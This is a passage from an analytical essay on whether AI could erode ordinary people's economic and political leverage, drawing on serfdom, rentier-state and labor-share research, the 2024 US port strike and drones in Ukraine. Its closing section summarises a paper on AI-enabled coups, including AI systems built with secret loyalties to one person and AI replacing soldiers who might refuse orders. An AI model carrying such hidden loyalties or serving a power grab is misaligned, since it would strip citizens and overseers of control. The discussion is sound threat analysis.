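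Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2015), in *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?*, give another reason for caution. They used several theories of protest to forecast the major nonviolent uprisings of 2011 and 2012, and all of their models had mixed results. They concluded that researchers should pay more attention to what people choose to do and less to the conditions in which they live. Kurzman and Leahey (2004), in *Intellectuals and Democratization, 1905–1912 and 1989–1996*, gave the leading role to intellectuals. They found historical evidence that this group was important in the wave of democratizations before the First World War. In the later wave, countries where more adults had higher education made larger democratic gains. Writers and students can rarely stop an economy, so if they drove these changes, workers' leverage was not the only route to democracy.

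Governments can also respond to workers without becoming more democratic. Elfstrom (2017), in *Resistance, Repression, Responsiveness*, assembled a record of strikes, protests and riots by workers in China. When unrest increased, so did spending on public security and the number of rulings in favor of workers in formal employment disputes. The government did not introduce competitive elections. These are correlations, but they fit a government that depends on its workers and fears them.

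### Workers whom employers forced to work

The main objection to this account of workers' power is that people who need workers can also force them to work, and may even do so because they need them. The economist Evsey Domar made this argument in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) about Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. He argued that the rulers in Moscow needed many more soldiers for their long wars against neighbors to the west and south than they could pay from taxes. They gave these soldiers land and expected them to live off the peasants who farmed it. But peasants were leaving for large areas of better soil opened up by conquests along the Volga, so landowners had to compete for those who stayed.

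Domar starts with a country where good land is available to anyone. A hired man won't work for less than he could make on his own farm, so an employer has to pay him everything he produces. The government can help employers by letting only a privileged class own land, but these landowners will still bid against one another for scarce workers until wages absorb nearly all the surplus. The bidding ends only when the government forbids peasants to move, which lets a landowner take everything above what the peasant needs to live. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work cannot all exist together, although any two of them can.

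On this view, Russian peasants lost their freedom because landowners needed them so badly. By contrast, Domar argued that if the population grows until a free worker earns no more than it costs to keep a slave, there is no point in owning people, and they become "free provided they stay poor." A world in which machines work more cheaply than any person can might be similar. Nobody would have an economic reason to enslave people, but people would have little to bargain with.

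Domar admitted that his theory did not explain what happened in England after the Black Death arrived in 1348. Labor became very scarce, which by his theory should have made serfdom harsher, but serfdom disappeared. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, a survey by Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, reports that about half of the English population were serfs in 1300, about 35 percent in 1400, and almost nobody by 1500. Landlords tried to prevent this, and the Statute of Labourers held down wages. But a landlord with empty fields could do better by paying the market wage than by obeying the law while his neighbors broke it, and over several decades the landlords stopped cooperating.

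Leaving helped the peasants more than the revolt of 1381 had. Research on 28 manors, described by Jedwab and colleagues, found that serfdom declined mainly because peasants left places where conditions were bad, and that resistance and formal grants of freedom mattered less. Yet east of the Elbe, where labor also became scarce, landlords introduced serfdom or made it stricter, mostly after 1500, and it lasted until the nineteenth century.

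*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models how scarcity could have both effects. An employer chooses how much force ("guns", or *g*) to use. Guns include guards, confiscated documents and friendly courts as well as actual weapons. The employer also offers a wage that depends on results. A worker who refuses the offer gets ū − *g*, the value of her best alternative minus the harm the employer does her before she escapes. A worker who accepts chooses how hard to work, and her effort determines the probability *a* that the work succeeds.

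The employer offers just enough to make her accept, so she ends up with ū − *g* either way. Each extra unit of guns lets the employer cut the wage for success by one unit. The employer pays that wage with probability *a*, so the extra unit saves *a* on average. The employer adds guns until the next unit would cost more than it saves, so an employer who wants more effort uses more force. Suppose the cost of guns leads the employer to choose *g* = 10*a*, and the worker's alternative, ū, is worth 10. If the employer wants success half the time, she ends up with 5. If her work is more valuable and the employer wants success eight times in ten, she ends up with 2.

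A coerced worker is therefore better off with a less productive employer, the opposite of what usually happens in a free labor market. A better alternative helps her both by raising ū and by making force less profitable. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, labor scarcity raises the price of the goods workers produce, which encourages employers to use force, as in Domar's account. But scarcity also improves workers' alternatives, which discourages force. It increases coercion only if the first effect is larger.

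In western Europe after the Black Death, peasants could go to a town or to another landlord who was short of workers. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and western demand for its grain made forced labor more profitable. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer this only as a plausible reading of the history. Jedwab and colleagues describe a rival explanation, that rulers allowed serfdom where they depended on nobles to fight for them. Western kings could increasingly pay for armies with taxes and loans, so they did not have to give in to the nobles' demands. In this account too, people gained concessions because their cooperation was needed, but those people were the nobles, and the peasants lost freedom as a result.

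Two studies have since tested whether scarce labor led to coercion in eastern Europe. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein and Ogilvie, 2017) used a tax register from 1757 to compare 11,349 villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. The same state governed all the villages and forbade landlords to compete for serfs by demanding less work. Landlords demanded moderately more forced labor in villages with more land per household, where labor was scarcer.

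Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, studied three outbreaks of plague in Estonia using thousands of serfs' labor contracts. The worst outbreak, in 1710–12, killed an estimated 57 percent of the population, but it struck some manors much harder than others nearby. Roads, soil and earlier labor dues did not predict these differences, which makes the comparison somewhat like an experiment. In 1732 the average manor demanded about 27 days of work a week for every six hectares or so allotted to serfs. A typical household had a quarter to a half of that much land, so it owed roughly 7 to 14 days a week, shared among several people. Manors whose population loss was one standard deviation larger demanded about two more days a week per six hectares in a simple comparison, and about five more when Raster relied on recorded plague deaths.

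These serfs had almost nowhere to go because the German-speaking landowners controlled access to the towns and returned runaways to each other. When the landowners abolished serfdom between 1816 and 1819, they kept the labor dues but let people move. Raster found that those who moved went to manors that demanded, on average, over two days less labor.

Employers have used milder forms of coercion in much more modern economies. In Britain, a worker who broke an employment contract could go to prison until 1875. Naidu and Yuchtman found in *Coercive Contract Enforcement* that prosecutions increased when rising prices made textile, iron and coal workers more valuable to their employers. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in counties that had prosecuted more workers. Many urban workingmen had gained the vote in 1867, which may help explain why Parliament acted.

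An employer can also weaken workers' bargaining position indirectly, by making their alternatives worse. In *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, Dippel, Greif and Trefler studied 14 sugar-growing islands in the British West Indies after slavery ended in 1838. In their model, plantation owners press the government to evict or jail people who farm small plots without permission, so that wage work becomes the best way left to make a living.

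### What need does and does not guarantee

Coercion changes the split in the bargaining example. Suppose again that the owner and the workforce produce 100 together and nothing apart, but that the owner can do 60 worth of harm to workers who refuse. Without a deal the owner has 0 and the workforce has −60, so a deal adds 160. Each side gets half of this gain on top of what it would have without a deal, so the owner ends up with 80 and the workforce with 20. The owner now has more to lose from a stoppage than in the original example, 80 instead of 50, but the workers get less because refusing would leave them with −60 instead of 0.

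Being needed is therefore not enough to give workers leverage. Serfs were about as necessary as workers can be, yet many had very little leverage. They were not free to leave, and they usually could not organize and hold out either. This weakens the simple explanation that workers became powerful because economies came to depend on them. It also means that open models, or anything else that helped people organize or leave, might have greatly helped workers whom employers still needed.

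Workers can gain leverage by withholding work, however, only if their employer needs them. No matter how free and well organized they are, they cannot threaten a loss larger than the employer would suffer without them. Serfdom is consistent with this, because serfs were needed but lacked leverage. None of these studies describes a counterexample, which would be a workforce that kept winning concessions by striking even though its employer could do just as well without it. People who gained political rights without being essential workers are easier to find, and citizens may have other kinds of leverage, such as the threat of revolt. The end of the need for labor would therefore not by itself prove that citizens had lost all their power.

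If AI let owners produce everything without workers, owners would lose nothing when workers left, and workers would no longer have the leverage that even coerced laborers had. A Russian landowner lost income when a serf died or ran away, so he had some reason to keep serfs alive and avoid driving them off. English peasants used landowners' dependence on their labor to gain freedom once they had somewhere else to go.

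## What happens when a state's revenue does not depend on its workers

Some governments already live mainly on income that few of their citizens help to produce, such as oil revenue, instead of taxes on their people's work. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Replacing workers with AI might put many more governments in that position, with revenue coming from data centers instead of oil. Several writers expect that those governments would then have little reason to listen to their citizens.

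Dario Amodei of Anthropic raised this worry in a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Democracy's balance of power, he said, is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value," and he found the prospect of losing that leverage scary. He suggested, as one remedy, a "token tax" of perhaps 3 percent on the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models, which the government would redistribute. Such a tax might make up for some lost wages, but it would not restore that leverage, because people who live on government payments have no work to withhold.

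### The intelligence curse

Researchers have long studied the resource curse, a term that the political scientist Michael Ross traces to 1993. The political version of the idea is that oil money helps autocrats stay in power. Oil can sell for far more than it costs to pump, and a ruler who controls the difference can keep taxes low and buy support with jobs, contracts and subsidies. Citizens who pay little tax may also take less interest in how the government spends money.

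The intelligence curse, proposed in 2025, applies this idea to AI. Its first premise is that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxes or profits, and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes wages gains when its citizens earn more, so it has reason to pay for schools, roads and reliable courts. A company that needs programmers has to offer them good salaries. The second premise is that AI will do most work better and more cheaply than people can. The third is that only a few companies and states will control AI, because it takes so much capital to build.

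If all three are true, companies stop hiring, and governments stop investing in people whose work no longer brings in revenue. People without income then have no economic way to change anyone's mind. One objection is that companies need customers. Proponents reply that owners of AI capital could trade with one another, and that their own projects, such as settling Mars or securing their position, could use most of the economy's output.

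A government has less financial incentive to invest in its people when less of its revenue comes from their work. Suppose a government collects 100 a year, 90 of it from taxes on people's work. A school program costs 5 and raises people's earnings by a tenth, so it brings in another 9 and the government gains 4. If only 10 of the 100 comes from people's work and the rest comes from AI, the same program brings in only 1, and the government loses 4. Repression also becomes cheaper. A crackdown that stops a fifth of all work for a year costs the first government 18 in lost taxes and the second only 2.

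AI earning more would not produce these results unless people also earned less. If AI brought in 900 on top of the original 90, the school program would still return 9 for 5. The crackdown would still cost 18, though a government with 990 could afford it more easily. Oil has a similar effect, because it adds income without making a country's people incapable of useful work. An oil-rich ruler who wanted even more money could often get it by educating them.

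Rulers who neglect schools anyway probably have political reasons. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers of oil-rich autocracies gain less from welfare spending and do not want its modernizing effects. Unlike oil, labor substitution would also remove the economic return on education, even for a ruler willing to accept the political risk.

### Soldiers, officials and the fear of redistribution

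*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from money to the other things a state needs people for. According to the paper, citizens influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also without trying, because an institution that needs their work cannot treat them too badly for long. Its examples include South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in public education. Both countries became democracies about two generations later.

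Police officers and soldiers come from the population, so if a government harms it too much, they may mutiny or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Individual officers can also refuse orders, and judges and civil servants use their own judgment when they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could replace people in all of these roles and let a government detect and stop protests before they grow.

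This can happen without anyone planning it. A government might automate its army because its rivals are doing so, and automate its offices because machines are cheaper and don't take bribes. The result could at first look like good government, with less crime, better services and regular elections. But politicians might increasingly depend on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. In the worst case, people would no longer be able to understand the rules they lived under, and the state would treat them as a nuisance.

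The two arguments therefore differ about who ends up in control. Proponents of the intelligence curse mostly imagine rulers and owners who get what they want at everyone else's expense, while Kulveit and colleagues think even the rulers may lose control. Kulveit and colleagues are also more suspicious of redistribution. If the government becomes the main distributor of wealth from AI, citizens lose their economic influence over it, and it gains economic leverage over them. A token tax could have this effect if it became most people's main source of income.

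Their claim about the influence people have without trying is hard to test because, as they acknowledge, nobody has ever seen a society whose institutions did not need people. Rentier states are the closest cases, but they still employ many people.

A 2021 forecast reached a similar conclusion while relying less on any one theory. States have existed for about five thousand years, and almost all of them were dictatorships until the last two hundred. Trends of that length have reversed before, as when democracy died out in some Greek cities that had been fairly democratic for about two centuries. The forecast gave odds of roughly four in five that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now, provided that people and states still exist. These odds are a judgment rather than a calculation, since nobody has counted how often two-hundred-year trends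 reverse. Some, such as the early spread of Christianity and Islam, continued for many more centuries.

The forecast also gave a reason to expect a reversal, based on Acemoglu and Robinson's work. Industry had left elites with less to lose from democracy and made resisting it riskier. In farming societies the rich owned land, which a popular government could easily divide up. Factories are harder to divide, and their owners can threaten to build elsewhere. Industrialists also benefited from educated workers, so they had less to fear from voters who wanted schools. Cities, mass armies and long supply chains made unrest more dangerous to elites.

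Full automation might reverse both changes. Most people would live on welfare or investments, and voters could demand much more redistribution without worrying that it would discourage anyone from working. Elites would have more to lose from democracy, and automated police could make unrest less dangerous to them. This argument would apply even if private owners, rather than the government, received nearly all the revenue from AI, as long as voters could tax it.

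In his review of explanations for democracy, von Knebel makes many of the same points and adds reasons why democracies survived once they existed. They tended to grow richer, win wars and handle information better than dictatorships. He cites an estimate that income per person rises by about 20 percent after a country becomes democratic. He thinks the advantage in handling information is the most likely to disappear. Soviet planners failed partly because they could not process enough information to run an economy from the center, but AI might let a future dictatorship do so.

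Von Knebel acknowledges weak points in these theories. An educated workforce benefits employers in general, and only after decades, so a single factory owner had little reason to support democracy to get one. He also accepts that autonomous weapons might spread beyond governments, in which case rulers would still have reason to appease their citizens. He and the political scientist Carles Boix both pay close attention to inequality and the concentration of capital, which could damage democracy even if the government still relied on taxing wages.

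These writers also disagree about whether people would be poor. Proponents of the intelligence curse idea expect governments to neglect citizens by default. Von Knebel thinks elites might instead provide basic services to keep people content, as the Gulf monarchies do, and that such autocracies could be the most stable of all because they would be popular.

### Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

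Researchers disagree about whether oil has made governments less democratic, which makes all of these forecasts less convincing. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, concluded that it had not. In their 2007 draft, they described Ross's influential 2001 finding that countries whose oil and mineral exports are large relative to their economies tend to be less democratic. They objected that such comparisons between countries treat Venezuela as though it might have developed like Denmark if it had never found oil. Colombia seemed to them a fairer comparison, because it was a poor, authoritarian neighbor that found very little oil.

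For their 2011 article, Haber and Menaldo collected data going back to 1800 and looked at how each country changed over time. Of the 53 countries they examined that relied heavily on natural resources, eight tended to become less democratic as resource income rose, 19 tended to become more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. Their main estimate, based on 163 countries, linked an extra $1,000 of oil income per person with a tiny gain in democracy the following year (0.055 points on a 100-point scale), whereas a resource curse would mean a decline.

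Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The big oil change*. They reproduced this estimate exactly from the same data but argued that most of the two centuries provided no evidence about rentier states. No country produced oil before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four produced at least $100 worth per person. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies took most of the profits from oil outside the West. Governments then seized the companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, the seizures raised governments' share of the profits from about half in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

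Andersen and Ross also objected to comparing oil countries only with their own past. Many of those countries became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without much oil democratized faster. The table shows a country's chance of becoming democratic in a given year.

| Period | Under $100 of oil per person | $100 or more | Under $500 | $500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.66% | 1.90% |
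| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 3.51% | 0.74% |

Before 1980, oil made no noticeable difference to whether an autocracy became democratic, but afterward oil producers were much less likely to do so. At the later rates, an autocracy with little or no oil would have about a 53 percent chance of becoming democratic over twenty years, compared with 27 percent for one producing at least $100 worth per person and 14 percent for a major producer.

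The table does not account for other differences between these countries. Many of the new democracies without much oil were in eastern Europe, where the collapse of Soviet power mattered a great deal. Andersen and Ross returned to Haber and Menaldo's statistical model, which controls for income, civil war, regional trends and lasting differences between countries, and allowed the effect of oil to change at some point in time. If the change came in 1984, an extra $1,000 of oil income per person afterward was associated with a loss of about 0.3 points in the democracy score over one year and 1.5 points over five.

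These effects are modest, and they depend on the year chosen for the change. If that year is 1980 instead, the losses are about a third as large and statistically uncertain. Andersen and Ross reply that governments took over their oil industries gradually, so no single year is exactly right. They also think the model understates the effect because it averages over all countries, while other research suggests that oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies. They admit that they can't prove the takeovers caused the change. Lall later used a statistical method to fill in missing data and also found a negative effect only after the takeovers.

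Andersen and Ross have the better case on this question, because a theory about governments that live on oil money should apply only once they receive it. But their result is narrower than the AI forecasts. It suggests that autocrats with large incomes of their own are harder to remove, but gives no reason to expect an established democracy to collapse because it became rich from something other than its people's work.

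### Fed, free and able to enforce it

Oil-rich countries differ enormously in how their people live. It helps to ask separately whether people have enough to live on, whether they are politically free, and whether they could do anything if the government tried to take either away.

Oil income does not determine whether a government provides for its people. Eibl and Hertog note that Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both desperately poor in the 1970s, and that each had slightly more than $8,000 a year per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, 159 of every thousand children born died young in 1971, but only 9 did by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 per thousand to 109, still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa, and most people remained very poor. Neither country was free, so a government that provides for its people may still give them no say.

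Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats each ruler faced. Rulers want to keep the money but also to survive, so they share more of it when they fear revolt. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970 in the middle of a rebellion in the south. When protests reached the country in 2011, he promised 50,000 jobs and payments to the unemployed. Omanis therefore had enough leverage to win material benefits, even though most of the government's revenue came from oil.

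Proponents of the intelligence curse doubt that the threat of rebellion would work against a government with advanced AI. A ruler can withdraw concessions once the danger has passed, as Richard II did in 1381. Better surveillance could reveal a rebellion before it started, and armed drones could defeat one already under way. If the proponents are right, AI might leave citizens without the threat that made Oman's government generous.

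Kuwaitis had generous benefits and an elected parliament that could question ministers and block laws. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis kept their benefits but had no ready way to get it back.

Norwegians are fed and free, and they can make their government keep them that way. Norway was a stable democracy from 1905, with working courts and little corruption, long before it found oil. It has saved much of the oil income in a public fund worth more than $300,000 per person. This is encouraging for other established democracies that might grow rich from AI. But only about 30 percent of Norway's public revenue comes from oil. The government relies on its people for most of the rest, and it also needs them to staff its offices and army. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can handle a very large windfall,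 but not whether one can last after its government stops needing the population.

### Where AI income differs from oil income

The comparison with oil is less alarming because private companies own most of the leading AI systems and receive the profits first. In this respect, AI resembles the oil industry before the 1970s, and Andersen and Ross found no strong evidence that oil hindered democracy in that period. A government would come closer to the later pattern if it took over AI companies or taxed them so heavily that they supplied most of its revenue. But most oil companies in the earlier period were foreign to the countries where they drilled, whereas AI companies may have great influence over their own governments.

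AI capital may also be easier to move than an oil field. Von Knebel describes Boix's theory that people with movable wealth fear democracy less because they can leave if voters tax them too heavily. Chips can cross a border, although the buildings and power plants that serve them cannot. This mobility might help protect elections, but it would also make the income from AI harder to tax, which might leave less money for voters. Von Knebel leaves open whether compute will play the same role as oil.

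In other ways, AI looks more dangerous than oil. Oil runs out or loses its value, so rulers have some reason to prepare for when they will need productive citizens. Saudi Arabia has tried to develop other industries, and it has loosened some restrictions on women over the same period. A government funded by AI would have no such reason to prepare. Oil exporters also rely on foreign buyers, whose governments can impose sanctions and whose economies depend on ordinary people's work and spending. In a highly automated economy, the main buyers of AI services could be other owners of AI capital.

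The most important difference between an oil state and an automated one is that the oil state still needs people to produce the oil, run the government and keep order. In the autumn of 1978, oil workers in Iran, the main subject of the first modern study of a rentier state (published in 1970), went on strike and cut off most of the country's oil exports. The shah had a large and well-equipped army, but many soldiers deserted, and in February 1979 its commanders declared it neutral. His government fell the same day. Oil had made the shah largely independent of taxpayers, but he still depended on a fairly small number of oil workers and on soldiers who were willing to shoot. A ruler who had automated both oil production and coercion would not need those workers or soldiers.

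## How far AI has replaced workers, taxpayers and soldiers

States still depend on people to produce, pay taxes and fight. No ruler has yet automated production and coercion enough to be unaffected if workers and soldiers quit. These three dependencies may end at different times. A country might, for example, get most of its revenue from machines while its army still needed human recruits.

### Work and hiring

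Workers in the United States received 67.8 percent of national income in 1987 and 58.4 percent in 2019, according to official data cited in *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026). Economists have attributed the decline to older kinds of technology, foreign trade, weaker unions, dominant companies and demographic change. Generative AI cannot have contributed, because ChatGPT was not released until 2022.

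The US unemployment rate shows little sign of mass replacement. It was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs that month, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That is far below the level Amodei warned of, though there is still time for his forecast to come true.

The clearest change is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used records from the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15 percent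 a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment was flat or rising where people used AI mostly to assist their work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused this. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the trends also began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

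*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI intensively had not reduced their total staff compared with other firms. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that nobody can yet determine the overall effect on jobs, and warns that companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs they made for other reasons.

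Evidence that AI has replaced workers is weaker still in Canada. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that between November 2022 and December 2025 employment grew at similar rates in jobs that AI might replace and in jobs barely exposed to it. Employment grew by about 5 percent among employees under 30 and about 10 percent among those aged 30 to 49, but the younger group lagged whether or not their jobs were exposed. The share of Canadian businesses using AI doubled to 12 percent, and about 6 percent of those users, or fewer than one in a hundred of all businesses, said they had cut jobs because of it. A later Statistics Canada study, reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, reached a similar conclusion. However, the Bank of Canada found that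 the risk of unemployment had risen in highly exposed occupations since 2019, mainly because unemployed people had more trouble getting hired.

Where these studies detect a change, it is mostly in hiring. This matters for leverage because people who were never hired cannot strike. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* notes that American unions have already won limits on surveillance and protections against displacement. Such contracts mainly help people who have jobs. An employer can honor one in full and still shrink its workforce by not replacing people who retire, without provoking the fight that a mass layoff would.

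Software is one of the fields where AI has taken over the most work. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most production code at Google DeepMind by October 2026, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure is good evidence that the company could not do without its engineers, but a poor measure of how many it needed. If each engineer learned to steer ten times as many changes, the figure could stay at 88 percent while nine out of ten engineers left.

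### Higher wages from a smaller share

A worker may reasonably ask why any of this matters if pay keeps rising. Autor and Kausik show that it can rise because labor's share is falling. The average wage is labor's share of output multiplied by output per hour of work:

wage = labor share × (output ÷ hours).

Suppose an hour of work, with the machines that go with it, produces $100, and workers receive 60 percent, or $60. New machines raise output to $130 and reduce the workers' share to 50 percent. The wage rises from $60 to $65, while the owners' income from the same hour rises from $40 to $65. In this example, workers gain as long as output per hour grows by more than 20 percent, because that growth makes up for their smaller share.

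For the United States, Autor and Kausik estimate that reducing labor's share by 1 percent (from 60 percent to 59.4 percent, say) raises the average wage by about 2.4 percent. The smaller share lowers the wage by 1 percent, but the extra output raises it by about 3.4 percent. By this estimate, the falling share produced about 16 percent of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They also estimate that in eleven other rich countries, where labor's share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, the rise held wages back. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because the equation accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the American data to which they fitted it. The result also assumes competitive markets, whereas companies that use market power to reduce labor's share simply pay workers less.

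In Autor and Kausik's model, automation raises wages only until labor's share of income falls to a certain level, after which further automation reduces them. If labor's share falls to zero, so do wages. Estimates from economies where workers get more than half of income are therefore no guide to what would happen if AI replaced all workers. Autor and Kausik also warn that a low labor share could endanger democracy, as mineral wealth has, if workers don't own much of the capital.

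Labor's share of income also doesn't measure workers' leverage. In the example with new machines, an owner whose machines can't run without workers would lose $65 for every hour of a strike, up from $40, while an owner whose machines run by themselves might lose almost nothing. Workers would have far more leverage over the first owner, even though labor's share could be the same in both cases.

### The last people on the dock

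Partial automation can leave the remaining workers with more leverage than before. For example, 1,000 dockworkers at a port might move 100 units of cargo a day by hand. After the port installs cranes, 100 workers might move 200 units. If they all went on strike, the port would lose twice as much cargo as it would have before, and each striker would hold up 2 units a day instead of 0.1. The owner could also afford to triple their pay, because the wage bill would still be 70 percent lower than before the cranes.

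American ports went through a change of this kind after shipping containers were introduced in the 1950s. In October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas. Analysts at JPMorgan estimated that the strike cost the US economy $3.8 billion to $4.5 billion a day, or around $90,000 a day for each striker, though the economy recovers some of that when delayed ships unload. The employers had offered raises of nearly 50 percent over six years, and the strike ended after three days when they raised the offer to 62 percent. The settlement of early 2025 kept a ban on fully automated equipment but let ports add some new machinery in return for job guarantees.

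The cranes were one of several reasons the union won. It was also well organized, the employers had no replacements who could run the ports, and President Biden, a month before an election, declined to use his legal power to suspend the strike. But even with these advantages, the union could not have imposed losses on that scale if each member had handled only as much cargo as a dockworker did in 1950.

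This leverage is real, but it belonged to 45,000 people in a country of about 340 million, and they used it for their own pay and job security, as unions normally do. Warehouse workers and truck drivers got nothing from it. The 900 workers who left the imaginary port also have no leverage there, no matter how powerful their former colleagues have become.

A ruler or employer can pay a few indispensable specialists extremely well, choose them for loyalty, hire them abroad or watch them closely, none of which would work on a whole population. The specialists' power to stop everything is also the strongest reason to automate their work next, which is why the longshoremen cared so much about machines. The best counterexample is Iran's oil workers, whose 1978 strike served a much larger movement, but they still had to decide to strike. Citizens who rely on specialists depend on their sympathy,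 and have no leverage of their own if they lose that sympathy.

### Taxes on work

The US government gets most of its revenue from taxes on work. In fiscal year 2024 it collected about $4.9 trillion, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Individual income taxes supplied 49 percent of this, payroll taxes 35 percent and corporate income taxes 11 percent. Some individual income tax is paid on dividends, capital gains and other income that isn't from work. If about two-thirds of it is paid on wages and other earnings, which is only a rough guess, then this share and payroll taxes together made up roughly two-thirds of federal revenue.

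Germany also relies heavily on taxing wages. Social security contributions, which employers and workers pay on wages, make up well over a third of its tax revenue, and personal income tax makes up about another quarter, according to figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for the early 2020s. Both countries depend on wages even more than their figures show, because people also pay sales taxes when they spend what they earn.

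These shares would fall if labor's share of income did. Suppose a government takes 30 percent of wages and 15 percent of income from capital, and that wages are 60 percent of national income:

| Labor's share of income | Tax from wages | Tax from capital | Total revenue | Part that comes from work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 | 6 | 24 | 75% |
| 45% | 13.5 | 8.25 | 21.75 | 62% |
| 30% | 9 | 10.5 | 19.5 | 46% |

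In this invented example, the government loses almost a fifth of its revenue as machines replace workers, because it taxes capital more lightly than work. The comparison with oil states tends to hide this possibility. The loss gives the finance ministry a strong reason to slow the replacement of workers or to tax capital more heavily. Until it raises taxes on capital, the ministry and the country's workers have much the same interests.

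Economic growth could restore the lost revenue. If automation increased output by about a quarter while labor's share fell to 30 percent, the government would again collect 24 units, less than half of them from work. Without growth, it could collect the same amount by raising the tax on capital to a little over 21 percent. Either way, the government would avoid a budget crisis and depend less on its workers than before. The taxes that might support people after AI replaces their labor would also let the government manage without that labor.

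Neither country is anywhere near this point. The United States collects roughly three times as much from payroll taxes alone as from taxes on corporate profits. Unless Congress changed the law, the federal government would still depend on taxes on wages even if AI companies' profits rose by a very large amount.

### Drones, recruits and coups

The war in Ukraine is the hardest test so far of whether machines can replace soldiers. By early 2025 small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, according to *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025), by Watling and Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank. Drones had taken over much of the work of artillery and scouts. Ground robots carried supplies, laid mines and evacuated some of the wounded along roads too dangerous for drivers.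 In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had carried out an assault near Kharkiv using only ground robots and flying drones, and in July 2025 another said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines with no infantry present.

But these attacks made news because they were unusual. People still held trenches, piloted most of the drones, repaired them and moved them to the front. Watling and Reynolds also reported that 60 to 80 percent of the small drones that pilots steer by video, a common type, failed to reach their targets. The war was the most drone-intensive in history, at least up to that point, and it still needed a mass army. Ukraine lowered its minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25 in 2024, while it was building drones by the million. President Zelensky put the armed forces at 880,000 in January 2025. That is nearly 3 percent of the perhaps 30 million people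 under the government's control, well above the average for great powers at war before the twentieth century.

Other European governments seem to have drawn the same conclusion. Latvia brought conscription back in 2023. Denmark extended its draft lottery to women in 2025 and decided to lengthen service from four months to eleven. Croatia's parliament voted in October 2025 to restore compulsory training, but only for two months. Germany passed a law in December 2025 that requires 18-year-old men to fill in a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve, but its parliament would have to vote again before anyone could be drafted. Germany's goal of 260,000 active soldiers equals about 0.3 percent of its population, a tiny fraction of the share it mobilized in the First World War. Governments want more soldiers than they did a decade ago, but the increase is small compared with the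 long decline that came before it.

The war in Ukraine is weaker evidence of what a ruler needs to control his own people. Russian troops could jam drones, shoot them down and attack with their own, so each side needed large numbers of people to keep its machines useful. An unarmed crowd has hardly any of these defenses. A state might therefore still need hundreds of thousands of soldiers to stop an invasion, but only a few hundred people and their machines to clear a crowd from a square.

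Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research group Forethought, that if AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to join a coup, a small group could seize power without their help. The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could deploy military and government AI that is openly loyal to him personally. Someone with access to a system's development could build in a secret loyalty. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

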